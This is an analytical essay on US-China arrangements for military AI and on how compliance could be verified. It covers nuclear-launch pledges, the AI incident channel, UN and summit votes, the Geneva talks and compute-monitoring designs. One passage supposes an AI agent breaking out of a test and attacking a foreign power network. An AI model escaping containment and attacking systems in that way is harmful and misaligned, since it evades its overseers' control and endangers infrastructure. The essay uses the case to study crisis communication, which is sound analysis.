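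Whether restraint lasts depends partly on how many states are involved, however useful the weapon is. The ABM and INF treaties had two parties, and both ended partly because of countries outside them. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing could hold for years and then fail because a third country had caught up.

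## What rivals have agreed on military AI, and whether it can be checked

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. Since 2024 they have said that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of this requires either country to give up a weapon or admit the other's inspectors.

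### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it, but Russia had not done so.

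The two leaders gave up little by making the pledge, because a ruler who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would be giving away his own greatest power. The pledge also covers only the final decision to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A state could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep the pledge, because its leader would still decide whether to launch, with a few minutes to judge whether the software was right.

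In late 2025 more than 100 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers usually resist rules about their arsenals that other states have written, so these votes don't show that either country wants to automate a launch.

### A channel for AI incidents

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" among the results. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where China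 writes "AI". The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, so the channel isn't only for systems that far exceed human abilities.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and began attacking the network of a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning would give Beijing another explanation and perhaps the technical details needed to stop the agent.

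Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said either side should be able to send such warnings quickly. But the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning helps only if the other side answers and believes it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

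The dialogue may matter more than the channel in the long run. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them. Shared tests would give the two governments a common way to describe a danger they now judge separately.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

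Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he described in several ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

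These would be very different rules. If an officer sent 500 drones to defend a strait and the drones picked their own targets for two days, the operation would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched it. His first version would seem to require a person to take part in every strike.

China's account does not settle which version is right. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The article does not mention military decisions or report any agreement about AI. China may have accepted the rule and left it out of the article, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a specific promise.

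Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" but did not describe them. As Treasury secretary, he has no authority over the armed forces. The American directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, so the Pentagon could probably accept any version of the understanding except the strictest without changing anything.

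Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to reject global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict, since he thought a rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". If the two leaders did agree on such a rule, it was probably because it was separate from their competition.

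Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could publish an agreed text on military AI there, but Reuters expected them to settle outstanding tariff issues.

### Votes and summits

Other governments have tried to set rules for military AI through the UN General Assembly and a series of summits on its responsible use. Neither the Assembly's resolutions on the subject nor the summit texts are legally binding.

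| Occasion | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
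| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In December 2023 the resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a later resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee and 5, now including the United States, voted against. The summits have lost support too. About 60 states endorsed the text at each of the summits in The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending did so in A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back compared with their adversaries.

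The American change of position is hard to explain by structural factors, because the United States had the same rivals and much the same power in 2025 as in 2023, but a different president. Under Biden it had also launched its own declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states joined, though China and Russia did not. If one election can move a great power from supporting such texts to opposing them, another could move it back, so an observer in Beijing would have reason to doubt any American promise made only in a statement.

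### The decision in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The last weapon they banned was the blinding laser, in 1995.

In November 2026 states met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. By midweek 98 states supported a legally binding one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. The talks broke down on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's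 *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The conference then agreed on a weaker commitment to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) treats the result as an opening, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses how little the parties agreed on. Both readings are fair, because the parties now have a mandate to write rules, but Russia or the United States can still veto them.

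JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. China has been more supportive of a ban in public, but it would ban only a very narrow class of weapons.

In a paper for the same forum in 2018, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind for a ban. They are powerful enough to kill, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed their makers' expectations. A loitering drone that hunts for tanks by itself would fall outside the ban if its operator could call it back. Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features, because such a weapon would endanger the army's own soldiers. China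 also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it did not call for a ban on developing them.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the great powers, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Even states that supported a ban may therefore leave it if the neighbour they fear most has not joined.

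### What a refusal reveals

Judging by these votes, Russia and the United States appear to want autonomous weapons. China's support for a ban is weak evidence that it wants limits, because its definition of the banned weapons would let it keep nearly everything it might build. In the payoffs used earlier, a government that valued being the only one with autonomous weapons at 5 could propose this ban as easily as one that valued it at 3.

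Refusing a ban is also weak evidence. A government in an assurance game would prefer that nobody had autonomous weapons, but it would still refuse a ban if it could not tell whether its rival was complying. The American and Russian refusals could therefore come from distrust or from a wish for advantage. To learn which, someone would have to offer both governments a limit that covered weapons they valued and came with checks they trusted. Nobody has yet designed such checks for autonomous weapons, so we can't tell from the diplomatic record what the three governments would do if the checks existed.

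### Two properties that make checking hard

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop a theory about which technologies states can limit. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. They argue that whether this prevents arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two apart, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

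Inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes things like trade secrets and unrelated military plans. Either problem alone may be manageable. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so rivals could watch shipyards from a distance. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors must go inside, but few countries have such plants, and inspectors can visit them without seeing the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be least likely when both problems occur together, as they did with aircraft between the world wars and still do with germ weapons.

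AI is not in one place on this map, because the answer depends on what a rule would limit.

| What a rule would limit | Can outsiders tell forbidden use from permitted use? | How deeply is it embedded? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose targets without human approval | Hardly, because the difference is in the software | Deeply, since armies and civilians use similar drones, cameras and chips |
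| Machines that decide on a nuclear launch | Not from outside, though the system has no civilian use | Hardly at all in the economy, but deeply in a state's most secret military network |
| Training for military purposes | Hardly, because one model can serve both purposes | Very deeply, since businesses use the same chips and data centres |
| Training above a certain size, whatever its purpose | Fairly well, because size leaves physical traces | Very deeply |

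Limits on autonomous weapons are the hardest to check. An inspector could find a camera and a processor in a drone, but after the inspector left, the operator could install software that lets the drone attack without human approval. States could more easily limit types of hardware, such as uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

Using the theory this way leaves out ordinary military secrecy, which is the obstacle to checking nuclear command. Nuclear command has no civilian use that could disguise it, but no government would let a rival study the network it uses to order a nuclear attack, because the rival might learn how to cut it.

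Inspectors could not verify a promise to train large models only for civilian purposes, since an army could copy a finished civilian model onto a few drives and adapt it. A limit on the size of all training runs would be easier to check, because inspectors would not have to know what a model was for. But it would also block large civilian models, including some that might have been useful in medicine or science.

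### How inspectors could check data centres

Advanced AI chips are well suited to counting because only a handful of companies can make them and the largest training runs need a great many. By early 2025, only a few companies had reached 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 of them.

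The strictest proposals are based on this calculation. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The low monitoring threshold fits the training limit, because 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

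*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers milder rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models before companies deploy them widely. It describes six largely independent ways to check what thousands of chips are doing. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting employees who report violations. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once.

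To check a declared data centre, inspectors might first compare its chips with a register that begins at the factory. A device on the cables between chips would record the traffic, because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. The operator would keep a log of the work and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each part, a short code that would no longer match if someone later altered the log. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the logged work on a sealed computer that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results match.

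Inspectors would have to repeat only a little of the work. Suppose the operator secretly spends 1% of the computing time on a forbidden run and disguises it in the log. If inspectors re-run 300 random pieces, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). If the operator uses only 0.1% of the time, inspectors would need to re-run about 3,000 pieces for the same chance, but the forbidden run would also take ten times as long.

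Another design puts the checks in the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a casing that reveals tampering. The processor would enforce agreed rules by itself, so inspectors would learn very little about the chip's work.

### Objections to the proposals

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested some of the technology they describe, including the sealed computer. The INF Treaty sensor had one narrow task, whereas this computer would have to run a rival's most valuable software without leaking any of it. If superintelligence is only a few years away, engineers may not finish the technology in time.

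Rivals also have to trust the monitoring devices. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, after American legislators had proposed requiring chips to report their location. Nvidia said it did not. A government that suspects an ordinary commercial chip will be even more suspicious of one designed to monitor its compliance. Washington would have the same doubts about Chinese chips, so the two sides would probably have to design the devices together and let each side pick random samples to take apart.

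Hidden chips may be a bigger problem, because inspections of declared data centres do not cover undeclared ones. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. A register that began now would miss those chips, and the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than the 29,000 chips needed for the run described above. A site with that many chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records would help find it, but many ordinary factories draw as much power.

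The limit would also have to keep falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods had been cutting the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 360 in four years. Developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results. Much of that work looks like answering users, so a device that measures traffic between chips could miss it. The Institute's draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, which would be much harder for inspectors to observe than a data centre.

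The trade-off between openness and safety is most direct in military data centres. A treaty that exempted them would leave a large gap, but inspectors allowed inside them might learn what the armed forces were using AI for. Dario Amodei has proposed having outside evaluators work in private companies, which would not solve this problem but would give governments some practice at lower stakes.

These objections are strong against a limit that must never fail, which a state would want if a few months of cheating could give a rival a decisive advantage. They are weaker if the agreement only has to make a large secret project slow, expensive and likely to be discovered within a year.

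### Which promises a rival could check

Most of what the United States and China have promised each other is in the part of this table where checking is hardest.

| Promise | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| A human decides whether to use nuclear weapons | No |
| A human takes part in major military decisions | Not beforehand, and only with the owner's records afterwards |
| Each side warns the other about serious AI incidents | Partly, when it notices an incident that nobody reported |
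| Companies test models before release | Partly, since outsiders can test a released model themselves |
| No uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons | Partly, from tests, bases and satellite photographs |
| No training run above a certain size | Partly now, and much better if the monitoring devices work |

Records could make the promise about military decisions easier to check. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep sealed evidence of the human decision behind each attack and publish only its digital fingerprint. If another state later disputed a strike, the attacker could open the record, and other states could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been changed. A government could still refuse to open the record or fake the evidence before sealing it, but it would have to plan the faking in advance for every strike that might be disputed. The bill that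 a US Senate panel approved in July would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected their targets, though only for American use.

A promise that nobody can check may still hold if both sides would behave that way anyway, and human control of a nuclear launch is probably such a promise. A ban on autonomous weapons is less likely to hold, since armies want these weapons and rivals could not see a violation in the software. Limits on large training runs would also be tempting to break, but the difficulty of checking them is partly an engineering problem. The two governments could start working on that problem without agreeing to any limit. They could build a monitoring device together and let each side's experts try to cheat it in a small data centre that holds no secrets.
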